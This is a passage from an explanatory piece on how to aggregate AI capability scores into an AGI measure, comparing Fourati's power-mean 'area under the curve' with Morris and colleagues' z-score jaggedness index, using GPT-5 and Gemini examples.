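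These scores are also old. In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' website for the definition still gave totals only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. When AI Frontiers shared Khoja and Hiscott's article again, Khoja added that the latest models had made him more confident in his forecast, but he gave no new scores. Newer models have probably narrowed some of GPT-5's gaps. For example, GPT-5 scored zero on adaptation, which means inferring a hidden sorting rule from feedback on each answer. The ARC-AGI-3 games require something similar on a larger scale, and GPT-6 Astra does much better on them than the average tester. But adaptation is worth only one point, and a few results like this aren't enough to work out a 2026 model's total.

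### Replacing the average

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that general intelligence requires adequate ability in every essential domain, and that the average rewards specialists. He doesn't choose one alternative. He uses a formula that includes the average, the other two means and the floor as special cases. For n scores s₁ to sₙ, it is

M(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + sₙ^p) / n)^(1/p)

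The exponent p controls how much strengths make up for weaknesses. At p = 1 the formula gives the average, and at p = −1 the harmonic mean. It approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0, and the lowest score as p falls without limit. Fourati averages M(p) over every p from −1 to 1 and calls the result the area under the curve. For the invented profile this is about 50.4, which passes by less than half a point.

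| Rule | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 27% | 58% |
| Geometric mean | 0% | 16% |
| Harmonic mean | 0% | 0% |
| Area under the curve | 7% | 24% |

(Fourati's average for GPT-5 is one point higher than the published total.)

GPT-5 no longer looks halfway to AGI under a geometric mean, but its new score depends on an arbitrary constant. A single zero makes the true geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny constant. His 16 per cent corresponds to a constant of about a millionth of full marks, which gives 15 per cent on the published profile. A ten-thousandth would give 24 per cent, and a hundredth would give 39. No test of memory can distinguish a millionth of full marks from a ten-thousandth, so we can't use the data to decide which figure is right.

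Scores near zero have too much influence for the same reason. Fourati imagines a "GPT-6" that differs from GPT-5 only in scoring 30 per cent for long-term storage instead of zero. The average would rise from 57 to 60 per cent, the geometric mean from 15 to 54 and the harmonic mean from zero to 49. He considers it a merit that modest progress on the worst weakness has such a large effect. Some long-term memory would be far more useful than none, but a model that remembered 30 per cent of what an educated adult does would still be unable to manage a long project, although a jump from 15 to 54 suggests that it could.

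Fourati supports his measure by comparing it with benchmark results. On ARC-AGI-2, GPT-5 got about 18 per cent in its Pro version and 10 per cent in another, which is closer to the 24 per cent his measure gives it than to its ordinary average of 58 per cent. GPT-4's 7 per cent is also close to its 6 per cent on a hard reasoning benchmark. This is weak evidence because the percentages measure different things. The average human tester got about 60 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, so a model could match an ordinary person there and still score far below 100. With an easier benchmark, the ordinary average would have been the closer match.

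He also applied the formula to 17 benchmarks for four models from 2025, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1. Models with similar averages differed considerably in how far their scores fell under stricter rules. However, the formula uses the share of correct answers without comparing it with people's. A test that nearly everyone fails can therefore lower a model's score even if the model does far better on it than people do. Converting every benchmark score into a human percentile first would reduce this problem.

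Fourati accepts that no single number can describe general intelligence, and recommends reporting the average next to a stricter measure. His curve is most useful for showing how much a verdict depends on the rule for combining scores. If two models have the same average, the one whose score drops more steeply as p falls has the worse gaps.

### Measuring unevenness separately

Morris and colleagues propose keeping unevenness out of the overall score and reporting it as an index of its own. Their method starts by converting each result into a z-score, which measures how far a model is above or below people's average in units of people's standard deviation. For task i, with model score x, human average μ and human standard deviation σ,

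zᵢ = (xᵢ − μᵢ) / σᵢ

A model that is vastly better than people at something could have a z-score of 50, which would swamp everything else. They therefore clip the scores, for example by counting anything above 3 as 3 and anything below −3 as −3. (On a bell curve, 3 is higher than 99.9 per cent of people.) The clipped z-scores form the model's jaggedness profile, and their standard deviation is the jaggedness index J:

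J = √( ((z₁ − z̄)² + … + (z_N − z̄)²) / N )

where z̄ is the average of the N clipped z-scores. J is 0 if the model is equally far above or below people at every task, so a model that is terrible at everything can be perfectly smooth.

Their example returns to Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores on the AIME mathematics competition and the first version of Chollet's puzzles. The standard deviation of people's scores was 3.5 on AIME and 22.8 percentage points on the puzzles, so the model's z-scores are

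mathematics: (13.20 − 6.24) / 3.5 = 1.99

puzzles: (41 − 64.2) / 22.8 = −1.02

With two tasks, the standard deviation is half the distance between the z-scores. Morris and colleagues did the same calculation for Gemini 3 Pro.

| Model | Mathematics | Puzzles | Average | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.99 | −1.02 | 0.49 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.29 | 0.47 | 1.38 | 0.91 |

Gemini 3 Pro, the newer model, is better at both tasks, and its scores are more even because it improved more at the puzzles. The older model was above the human average when its two scores were averaged but below it on its weaker task, so its verdict depended on whether the rule used the average or the lowest score. Gemini 3 Pro passes under either rule.

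Morris and colleagues offer this example to illustrate the method, and two tasks are far too few to describe a model. The example also compares the models with contestants on mathematics but with ordinary adults on the puzzles. Nearly all adults would score close to zero on AIME, so if they were the comparison group for mathematics too, both models' mathematics scores would fall outside the scale and be clipped to 3. The index would then rise from 1.50 to (3 + 1.02) / 2 = 2.01 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.91 to 1.26 for Gemini 3 Pro.

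The tests' maximum scores distort the index too. A perfect AIME score of 15 is a z-score of 2.50, while 100 per cent on the puzzles is 1.57. A model with full marks on both tests would still have an index of 0.47. As models approach full marks, J increasingly measures how well people did on the tests.

A model's J should also be compared with that of individual people, whose abilities are uneven too. If every pair of abilities has a correlation of 0.5, a typical person's J across ten abilities is about 0.67. The model with percentiles from 99 to 5 has a J of about 1.26, nearly twice as high.

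Under the same assumption, roughly one person in 14 would have a gap between two abilities as wide as Gemini 3 Pro's, but only about one in 380 would have one as wide as Gemini 2.5 Pro's. If ordinary adults replaced the AIME contestants, with mathematics clipped to 3, only about one person in 90 would have a gap as wide as Gemini 3 Pro's, and fewer than one in 10,000 would have one as wide as Gemini 2.5 Pro's.
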